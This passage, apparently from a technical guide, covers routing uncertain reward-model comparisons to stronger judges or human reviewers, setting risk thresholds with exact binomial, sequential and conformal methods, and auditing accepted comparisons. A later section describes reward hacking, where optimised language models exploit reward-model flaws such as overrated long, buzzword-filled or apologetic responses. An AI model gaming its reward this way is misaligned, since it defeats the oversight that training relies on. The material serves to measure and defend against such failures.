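Much of the RM-Bench improvement comes from mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 alone is right on 95.7% and 87.8% of comparisons. At 44.1%, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% in mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% in code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% in chat. A human reviewer without tools might show a different pattern.

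In the RewardBench safety category, however, uncertainty routing seems to have brought no benefit. The judge is barely more accurate than the reward model there, at 91.1% against 89.4%. With 42.5% of comparisons sent to the judge, accuracy was 90.0% when the router chose the most uncertain ones and 91.6% when it chose at random. The random result is probably partly luck, since it exceeds the judge's own accuracy. Random routing at that rate should give about 90.1%, close to what the uncertainty score achieved.

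A reviewer can be worth using even if they are no more accurate than the reward model on average. In RewardBench's chat category, the reward model was right on 95.8% of comparisons and the judge on 95.5%, but together they reached 98.3%. They made different mistakes, and the uncertainty score sent many of the reward model's mistakes to the judge.

Uncertain comparisons also took longer. When each method sent 24.1% of RewardBench comparisons, the run took 540 seconds with uncertainty routing and 361 with random routing. The reward model alone takes 107 seconds, so the uncertain comparisons added 70% more time than the random ones. In 541 seconds, random routing could send 42.5% of comparisons and reach 89.1%. Uncertainty routing is 2.4 points better than random routing for an equal number of calls and 1.5 points better for equal time.

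Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model by reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a strong judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without routing. With uncertainty routing, the win rate was 28.9% when 6.6% of calls were routed and 29.8% when 18.3% were. With random routing, it was 26.5% at 6.4% of calls and 28.5% at 17.5%.

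Random routing at the lower rate did worse than no routing, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model, which suggests that differences of a point or so are partly noise. On MT-Bench, random routing at its lowest rate scored 7.71 out of 10 against 7.65 for uncertainty routing, but it scored lower at the two higher rates. The downstream evidence favours uncertainty routing, though much less strongly than the accuracy results do.

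Xu and colleagues chose SNGP based on the expected-gain argument that a judge can't do much about comparisons on which people disagree, but can help with comparisons that are unfamiliar to the reward model. The argument is sensible, but random routing is a weak control for it. Sending the judge the comparisons with the smallest margins would have tested whether a distance score is better for deferral than the margin, which the reward model already provides.

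### Using a small number of human labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to decide which preference labels people should check. GPT-4o labeled every comparison, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. They then ranked the comparisons by the reward model's margin in favour of GPT-4o's choice. A large positive margin means that the two agree, while a small or negative one suggests that GPT-4o's label is wrong. People relabeled comparisons near the bottom of the ranking, and the method reversed GPT-4o's labels at the very bottom without human review. The researchers retrained the reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

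With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, accuracy on separate test comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of TL;DR, a summarization dataset, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Each of these human labels brought 15.9 times as much improvement as a randomly chosen one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

Replacing 6% of the verdicts can by itself remove at most 6 points of error, so most of the 15-point gain must have come from retraining. People relabeled about 24% of the comparisons in a random quarter of the dataset and none elsewhere, and the retrained reward model generalized from those labels to the rest.

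During retraining, the researchers repeated each human label several times in the data and left out doubtful GPT-4o labels. Accuracy on HH-RLHF after five rounds was 87.7% with these two steps and 75.8% without them. Choosing the right comparisons for people to check helped very little until the training procedure gave their answers enough weight.

*RLTHF* took its human labels from the datasets' existing annotations, so it doesn't measure how often new reviewers would err on the difficult comparisons. It does show that a review can be worth more than $p - q$ if its verdict is also used in the next round of training. A team that retrains regularly may reasonably review some comparisons because they are common and poorly understood, even if the immediate gain is small.

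### Training a model to defer

So far, the uncertainty score has come from a model trained without information about its reviewers. Learning to defer instead trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag give a classifier one extra output, for deferral. A pairwise reward model would have three: $y$ is better, $y'$ is better, and defer. If $s_{\text{right}}$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct verdict and $s_{\text{defer}}$ the probability that it assigns to deferral, the training loss on one example is

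$$-\log s_{\text{right}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert is right}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}$$

Training always pushes the model towards the correct verdict, and also pushes it towards deferring when the expert is right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss gives the rule stated earlier for free reviews.

The simpler alternative to joint training is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and send each case to the classifier or the expert, whichever seems more reliable. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then uses its limited capacity on cases the expert could have handled. In simulations with two groups of cases, where the expert was reliable on one group and the models could only draw straight boundaries, joint training beat this alternative by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 2,000 training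 images from CIFAR-10 and an expert who always recognised five of the ten classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the alternative.

Their most realistic test used CIFAR10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images. They simulated a typical annotator by drawing one of those labels at random for each image, and the drawn label was right 95.2% of the time.

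| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on decided images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Separate confidence estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

From these averages, the annotator's accuracy on deferred images was about 93% with joint training and 91% with separate estimates, both below the overall 95.2%. The images that were hard for the classifier were also harder than average for people, so using the annotator's overall accuracy to predict system error would have underestimated that error.

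Joint training gained its 1.2-point advantage while deferring 48.3% of the images, compared with 20.5% for the other system, which is about 23 extra reviews for each extra error prevented. If a review costs more than about 4% of an error, the less accurate system has the lower total cost. Mozannar and Sontag trained as if reviews were free, so the extra deferrals aren't a flaw in their method, but a team with a fixed budget would need to compare the two systems at the same coverage. It could do this by ranking cases by how far the deferral output exceeds the highest verdict output.

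A low overall system error can also hide worse results for some groups. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured the difference in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The difference was 0.03 for a simulated expert and 0.226 for the classifier alone, but it was 0.449, nearly double the classifier's figure, when the system chose between them by confidence. For a reward model, the system error is worth checking separately for each language, topic and kind of user.

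Joint training needs expert decisions on training examples, and these are expensive to collect. For CIFAR10H, Mozannar and Sontag had them for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict the annotator's errors and used its predictions to fill in the other 50,000. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later work on missing expert labels, multiple experts and control over each expert's workload. A team that already has a reward model will probably find it easier to start by estimating reviewer error separately, because this requires no retraining.

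### A procedure for choosing the score

When a number needed to choose between scores is missing, it is nearly always the reviewers' error rate on the comparisons each score would send them. A pilot study comparing two scores for the same reward model needs to cover only the comparisons that one score sends to reviewers and the other leaves to the model. Comparisons that both scores send to reviewers add the same amount to the system error under each score, so they don't affect the difference.

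Suppose two scores each withhold 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and 120 of those are the same. To compare the scores, reviewers need to judge only the 160 that one score withholds and the other doesn't. Of the 80 that only the first score withholds, the model gets 32 wrong and reviewers get 24 wrong, so review removes 8 errors. Of the 80 that only the second withholds, the model gets 24 wrong and reviewers get 6 wrong, so review removes 18. System error is therefore 1 percentage point lower with the second score (10 fewer errors in 1,000), even though it withholds fewer of the model's mistakes. The 95% interval is about ±1.5 points, so the team would need more than twice as many comparisons to be confident of a difference that size.

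If the budget is fixed, the steps are:

1. For each candidate score, including the absolute margin, withhold the most uncertain share that the budget allows. If the budget is in hours, use the time that those comparisons actually take.
2. Have reviewers judge the comparisons on which the scores differ, with their usual tools and time limits and without seeing the reference labels.
3. Calculate the difference in system error between the scores, with an interval from the paired bootstrap, and choose the lowest. If the interval includes zero, choose the score that is cheaper to compute.
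4. Have reviewers also judge a sample from the least uncertain part of the withheld group. If they make more errors there than the model does, use less of the budget.

If the accuracy target is fixed, the team should find the smallest amount of review at which each score meets it. This requires reviews at several budget levels, because system error can rise again as the budget grows. In the ten-comparison example, a target of 12% system error requires 20% review with score B and 50% with score A. Only score A can meet a target of 5%.

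Some error targets can't be met with any review budget. If reviewers err on 25% of RMB's helpfulness comparisons, having them review 30% would lower the system's error to about 16%. Having them review the rest as well would raise it to 25%, because the model errs on only 12% of those comparisons. To reach 10%, the team would need better reviewers or a better reward model.

If neither the budget nor the target is settled, the team can plot system error against the share reviewed for every score and mark the range of budgets it considers possible. One score may be the better choice across the whole range, as B is between 20% and 40% review, where it is never worse than A. If the range runs from 20% to 50%, B's system error could be up to 10 percentage points higher than A's, while A's could be up to 20 points higher than B's, so B is the safer choice. A team with the resources to compute both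 scores can postpone the decision and switch when it knows the budget.

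## Setting the threshold and checking that it still holds

After choosing an uncertainty score, a team still needs to set a threshold. If it takes the largest coverage on the risk–coverage curve at which the measured selective risk meets the target, the true selective risk will exceed the target about half the time.

Suppose the target is 10% and the true selective risk at some threshold is exactly 10%. In a sample of test comparisons, the measured risk is below 10% about half the time. When it is, the team moves on to looser thresholds until the sample shows too many errors. The team therefore tends to choose a threshold where the sample happened to contain few errors, so the risk on new comparisons tends to be higher than the measured risk.

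In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often this happens when language models judge pairs of responses. They randomly split each dataset 1,000 times, chose a threshold on one part and checked it on the other. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, the threshold met its target in 47.5% of splits on TL;DR, 54.4% on Chatbot Arena and 56.5% on Auto-J, a benchmark for judges.

### How many comparisons a claim needs

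The simplest bound applies when the team fixed the threshold in advance and the reward model makes no errors on the comparisons it accepts. If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ accepted comparisons would be $0.95^n$, which is 5.1% for 58 comparisons and 4.8% for 59. So 59 accepted comparisons without an error are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that selective risk is below 5%. Claiming a risk below 1% takes 299. Withheld comparisons don't count, so at 60% coverage a team needs to label about 99 comparisons to get 59 accepted ones.

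When there are errors, the exact binomial bound replaces this formula. With $k$ errors among $n$ accepted comparisons and a failure probability $\delta$, the upper bound is

$$R^+ = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent comparisons that each have error probability $R$. In other words, $R^+$ is the highest risk that would still produce so few errors at least 5% of the time, if $\delta$ is 5%.

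If a team finds 2 errors in 124 accepted comparisons, the measured risk is 1.6%, but the true risk could be higher. If the true risk were 5%, the probability of two or fewer errors would be just under 5% (0.2% for none, 1.1% for one and 3.7% for two). The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true risk is below 5%.

| Errors found | Accepted comparisons needed to claim a risk below 5% |
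|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 5 | 208 |
| 10 | 336 |

The reward model from the earlier examples got 60 of its 600 accepted comparisons wrong. Its measured risk is 10%, but the exact upper bound on its true risk is 12.2%. We could claim a risk below 10% only if it had made at most 47 errors.

The bound assumes independent comparisons. Several comparisons share a prompt in a benchmark such as RM-Bench, so a team can use one comparison per prompt.

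A team that tests 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes can't claim 95% confidence in it, because each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The standard correction divides the allowed 5% chance of passing by luck by 20, which raises the requirement from 59 error-free comparisons to 117.

### Testing thresholds in order

Jung and colleagues avoid that correction by testing the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. Applied to a reward model, their method works as follows:

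1. Choose a target risk $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, for example 10% each.
2. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.
3. On a labeled calibration set, count the comparisons accepted at the strictest threshold and the errors among them, and compute $R^+$.
4. If $R^+$ is at most $\alpha$, test the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

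The procedure can choose a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. Because that is a single exact test, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, however long the list is. The guarantee assumes that the calibration comparisons are drawn independently from the same population as the comparisons the model will decide later.

The drawback is that an unlucky cluster of confident errors can end the search early, even if looser thresholds would have passed. The strictest threshold also has to accept enough comparisons to pass. When $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, it needs at least 22, even if none is an error.

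The experiments used $\delta$ = 10%, so the method should meet its target in at least 90% of splits. It did so on all three datasets, with calibration sets of 392 to 500 comparisons.

| Dataset | Target risk | Coverage, tested in order | Splits on target | Coverage, read from the curve | Splits on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 15% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
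| Auto-J | 20% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 42.9% | 56.5% |

The guarantee can still reduce coverage, because with the same judge and confidence score, the sequential test can never accept more comparisons than the curve-reading rule. Jung and colleagues probably made up the lost coverage by using a better confidence score and a cascade of three judges, in which each judge passes its low-confidence comparisons to the next. In a cascade, the team tests each judge on the comparisons that the earlier ones withheld and divides $\delta$ by the number of judges. For a reward model backed by one stronger judge, that means a 5% failure probability for each.

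### The conformal method

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee that lets the judge decide more comparisons. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but not with high confidence for the threshold a team ends up with.

1. Choose a target risk $\alpha$ and compute the uncertainty score for every labeled calibration comparison.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted comparisons $A$ and the errors $E$ among them.
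3. Check whether $E \le \alpha A - 1$.
4. Use the loosest threshold that meets this condition. If none does, abstain on everything.

Subtracting 1 allows for the possibility that the next comparison is an error. With a 10% target, a threshold can pass with up to 59 errors in 600 accepted comparisons, while the exact 95% bound allows at most 47. If there are no errors, 10 accepted comparisons are enough to pass, compared with 29 under the exact bound.

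The method assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration comparisons together with the new ones would not change their joint distribution. Badshah and colleagues set a 10% risk target and tested four judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using 1,000 random splits for each combination. The average risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations. Coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for a larger one on RewardBench.

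Their proof has a weak step, however. It swaps the new comparison with one from the calibration set and assumes that the threshold stays the same, although the threshold depends on which comparisons are in that set. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that this is harmless for a loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk can go up or down, so a guarantee needs an extra allowance. For a closely related rule, he bounds it by

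$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration comparisons and $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one comparison is removed. With 1,000 comparisons, a 10% target and an average $K$ of 5, the allowance is 0.9 errors per 100 comparisons. At 50% coverage, that is up to 1.8 points of selective risk.

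Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the score orders comparisons well, and a team can estimate $K$ with a bootstrap. In *SCOPE*, average risk never exceeded the target, which fits that expectation. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a general rate for such problems. With $m$ candidate thresholds and $n$ labels, the excess risk is of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so adding labels reduces it much faster than removing thresholds.

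### What carries over to a reward model

Both methods use only the number of accepted comparisons and the number of errors, so they work with any uncertainty score, including a margin or an ensemble's spread. The two papers' confidence scores are less directly applicable to reward models. Jung and colleagues prompt a language model with examples of different annotators' choices and measure how much the simulated annotators agree, which an ordinary reward model can't do.

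Badshah and colleagues show the judge the two responses in both orders, average the two preference probabilities and use the entropy of the average as their score. Order makes no difference to an ordinary reward model, so the average is $\sigma(m)$, and its entropy falls steadily as the absolute margin grows. Their score therefore ranks comparisons exactly as the absolute margin does, and a team with a Bradley–Terry reward model can use the margin directly.

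The closest published test used Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a judge that its developers fine-tuned for pairwise reward modeling. With a 10% target, the results over 1,000 splits were:

| Benchmark | Coverage | Average risk | Standard deviation of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.0% | 9.8% | 2.3 points |
| RewardBench | 99.6% | 9.4% | 0.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 39.5% | 9.8% | 2.1 points |

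The judge was wrong on only 9.6% of RewardBench comparisons even when it withheld none, so RewardBench hardly tested the threshold. On MT-Bench, risk averaged close to the 10% target but varied widely across splits, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of them. Some of that variation is sampling noise in the test half. Even so, a team that will set one threshold and rely on it for months should use the sequential test. The conformal method suits a team that recalibrates often and cares about its average error over many thresholds.

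Badshah and colleagues also ran the sequential test on MT-Bench, where it covered 17% to 23% of comparisons, while their own method covered 25% to 54%. They gave the sequential test a confidence score with only three possible values, so its threshold could include few comparisons beyond those on which all the simulated annotators agreed. A fair evaluation would give both methods the same continuous score.

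Noisy labels are a bigger obstacle for reward models. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, coverage for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 2.2%. Because of the risk floor described earlier, hardly any threshold can pass a 10% test when 10% of the labels are wrong, except by luck. The random flips made the threshold too cautious, since the true risk also fell. Mistakes that raters share with the reward model make the threshold too loose.

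### An average over topics

Both guarantees cover the average risk over comparisons like those in the calibration set. Suppose 500 of the 600 accepted comparisons are everyday questions, with 25 errors, and 100 are medical questions, with 35. Selective risk is 10% overall, but 5% on everyday questions and 35% on medical ones. If medical questions become half of the accepted comparisons, selective risk doubles to 20% with no change in the model or threshold.

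Badshah and colleagues tested the effect of a changed mix by setting thresholds for a 10% risk target on one benchmark and applying them to another. Thresholds from RewardBench, which is easier, gave risks of 14.9% to 20.3% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Thresholds from those two benchmarks gave risks of only 3.5% to 6.7% on RewardBench, but the judges abstained on many comparisons they could have decided safely. Transferring thresholds between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena did much less harm, with risk reaching 12.2% at most.

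Jung and colleagues tried a smaller change, calibrating thresholds on responses from one group of language models and testing them on responses from another. The thresholds still met their targets in more than 90% of splits, but none of the models had been trained to score well with the judge.

A team that needs a guarantee for each topic has to calibrate each one separately. To claim a risk below 5% on ten topics, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, it would need 104 error-free accepted comparisons per topic, or 1,040 in total. It may be more practical to calibrate only the few topics where errors matter most and send comparisons on other sensitive topics to reviewers.

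### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

A team can keep the threshold fixed and let the number of reviews vary, or it can review a fixed share of each batch, which makes the threshold vary. Suppose the reward model errs on 40% of comparisons with uncertainty above $t$ and on 10% of the rest. Normally, 200 comparisons in a batch of 1,000 have uncertainty above $t$.

| Batch of 1,000 | Above $t$ | Reviews, fixed threshold | Selective risk | Reviews, fixed 20% share | Selective risk |
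|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 200 | 10% | 200 | 10% |
| Hard | 500 | 500 | 10% | 200 | 21% |
| Easy | 50 | 50 | 10% | 200 | 10% |

On the hard batch, the fixed threshold keeps selective risk at 10% but needs 500 reviews. The fixed share needs only 200 reviews but leaves the model to decide the other 300 comparisons, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. On the easy batch, the fixed share sends reviewers 150 extra comparisons that the model gets right 90% of the time, and reviewers who err on 15% of them would make the result worse.

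The fixed threshold controls risk only as long as comparisons with a given uncertainty score keep the same error rate. If the model instead decides a fixed share of each batch, the guarantees above don't apply, because whether it decides a comparison depends on the other comparisons in the batch.

The same threshold can send very different shares of pairs for review. Xu and colleagues found that a threshold of 1.35 sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs to the stronger judge but only 6.6% of pairs in online training. A team that had planned its budget from RewardBench would have reserved nearly four times as many calls as it used. Xu and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 1.20 to send 18.3% of pairs in online training. The 6.6% share means only that fewer pairs were far from the reward model's training data, not that the model made fewer mistakes on them.

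For most uses, a fixed threshold with a cap on reviews is a sensible compromise. When a batch exceeds the cap, the team should drop or postpone the excess comparisons, because letting the model decide them would bring back the 21% risk.

### How optimisation breaks the calibration

A calibration set usually contains responses chosen without regard to their rewards. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a winner's curse, after the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize.

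Suppose 2% of a language model's responses have a flaw that the reward model always overrates, giving them the highest reward in any group. About 4% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw has little effect on the risk measured in calibration. In best-of-64 sampling, at least one of the 64 responses has the flaw 73% of the time, and the reward model then picks a flawed response. Its margin over the responses without the flaw is large, so a margin threshold accepts the choice. Making the threshold stricter doesn't help, because these margins are among the largest.

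Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why average accuracy can miss this. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the reward distribution is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 1% for a single response and 47% for 64. If $Q(u)$ is the average quality of responses at reward rank $u$, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest, the average quality of the winner is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

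As $N$ grows, best-of-N puts nearly all the weight on the top-ranked responses. In simulations where bad responses had the noisiest rewards, it ended up worse than choosing at random, even though the rewards ranked up to 82.8% of pairs correctly.

The evidence from real reward models is more reassuring. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on the five PPE Correctness tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. A larger $N$ rarely lowered the share of correct answers, and did so only in code generation. In a separate mathematics test, accuracy peaked at $N=4$ and had fallen by 6 points at $N=256$ when the reward model was given the answers without the questions, but they found no clear decline when it was also given the questions. Still, the threshold can fail while best-of-N keeps improving, because the selected responses may be better than average and yet wrong far more often than the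 calibration implied.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that standard best-of-$N$ sampling improved and then got worse as $N$ grew, and attributes the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data. A score that measures distance from the training data could flag these responses.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because the language model changes during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model then exploited this. Pan and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A long response full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20 and a helpful short one gets 8. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group average of 9, so it pushes the language model strongly towards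 the long response and slightly away from the helpful one. If these were Bradley–Terry rewards, the margin of 12 would imply a preference probability above 99.99%, so almost any margin threshold would accept the mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that accurate predictions on the original preference data don't guarantee good behaviour on the responses a language model produces after optimisation. As a remedy, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested retraining the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to training responses that the current language model is likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chat. Each retraining changes the rewards and their scale, so it also requires a new threshold.

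Selecting less aggressively may help too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, replaced the top-scoring choice with a random draw that favours high scores. The benefit was modest, and no single setting worked best for every type of error.

The calibration set should therefore come from the system as it will run. For best-of-64 sampling, that means labeling comparisons between the winning responses and other responses to the same prompts. Gui and colleagues suggest a related check on $N$. On half of the prompts, a team tests whether the four highest-scoring of 32 responses are correct more often than the average response. If they aren't, the team chooses a smaller $N$ and checks that it helps on the other half. This test predicted where a smaller $N$ would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy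 did, so its main advantage is showing which values of $N$ are risky.

### What dropping comparisons does to training data

A threshold that meets its risk target can still harm a training set, because the comparisons it removes are not a random sample. Suppose a dataset has 800 comparisons in English and 200 in Swahili, and the reward model abstains on 15% of the English ones and 60% of the Swahili ones. Dropping those comparisons leaves 680 in English and 80 in Swahili, so the Swahili share falls from 20% to 10.5%. A reward model trained on the remaining data will probably be less certain about Swahili, and the next round of filtering will remove more of it.

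Filtering also tends to remove comparisons that people disagree about. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on comparisons the system decided, compared with 81.5% on those it withheld. The two groups of comparisons didn't differ significantly in the responses' relative length or word overlap, so the system seems to have withheld comparisons that people also found harder to settle.

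A new reward model trained only on the easier comparisons can become overconfident. If the filter removes most comparisons on which people are nearly split, few training examples remain that would teach the model to predict small margins. Its margins on disputed comparisons may then be too large, so the old model's threshold would accept too many of these comparisons.

Giving the remaining Swahili comparisons more weight would restore the balance of languages but not the difficult cases, since the remaining comparisons are the easiest. It would be better to label a random tenth of the withheld comparisons and count each labeled one ten times in training. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators to fill gaps in the preference data. The team can then train one model on the filtered data and another with the labeled sample added, and compare the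 two on an unfiltered test set.

### Auditing accepted comparisons

Reviewers normally see only the comparisons that the model defers to them, so they miss its confident mistakes. To find those mistakes, a team needs to have people judge a random sample of accepted comparisons without seeing the model's verdict.

Suppose the target risk is 10% and the team audits 300 accepted comparisons. The threshold passes if the team finds at most 21 errors, because if the true risk were 10%, an audit would turn up that few less than 5% of the time. If the true risk is 5%, the threshold passes about 95% of the time. At 7%, it passes only a little more than half the time, so a team whose true risk is close to the target needs a larger audit. An audit of 100 would allow at most 4 errors, and a threshold with a true risk of 5% would fail it 56% of the time. An audit of 300 takes 52 hours at the 10.4 minutes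 per comparison that careful raters needed.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they err at random on 8% of comparisons, a true risk of 5% appears as 12.2%, and the threshold will probably fail. A team can reduce this problem by having specialists or several raters judge every audited comparison. It should label the calibration set the same way so the two risks are comparable.

The team should also report coverage and risk by topic, language and source of responses. Measuring coverage requires no labels, so the team can check it on every batch. Risk estimates by topic are much less precise than the overall estimate, because an audit of 300 comparisons spread evenly over six topics has only 50 for each. Five errors in 50 are consistent with a true risk of up to about 20%. Sampling more from the important topics helps, as long as the team weights the results by each topic's real share when it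 calculates the overall risk. The audit should include winners from best-of-N sampling as a separate group.

Several events should lead to recalibration:

- The audit finds more errors than the limit allows. Over twelve monthly audits, a threshold with a true risk of 5% has a 46% chance of failing at least once, so it is worth repeating a failed audit on 300 new comparisons first.
- Coverage changes by more than chance would explain. At 60% coverage, a batch of 1,000 independent comparisons normally stays within 3 points of that figure. A rise is as much a warning as a fall, because optimisation can increase the margins of overrated responses.
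- The team retrains the reward model, changes $N$, adds a new source of prompts or gives raters new instructions.
- The language model has gone through a set number of training updates since the last calibration.

The team can use audited comparisons alone to justify a stricter threshold but not a looser one, because the model accepted all of them under the current threshold. Suppose the model accepted 6,000 comparisons and reviewers judged the other 4,000. If the team audited 300 of the accepted comparisons, or one in 20, it can add a random one in 20 of the reviewed comparisons, which is 200. If reviewers judged both groups with equal care, the combined 500 form a calibration set with the same mix as the incoming comparisons, and the team can use either method to set a new threshold. The next audit then has to use new comparisons, because the team used these 500 to choose the threshold.
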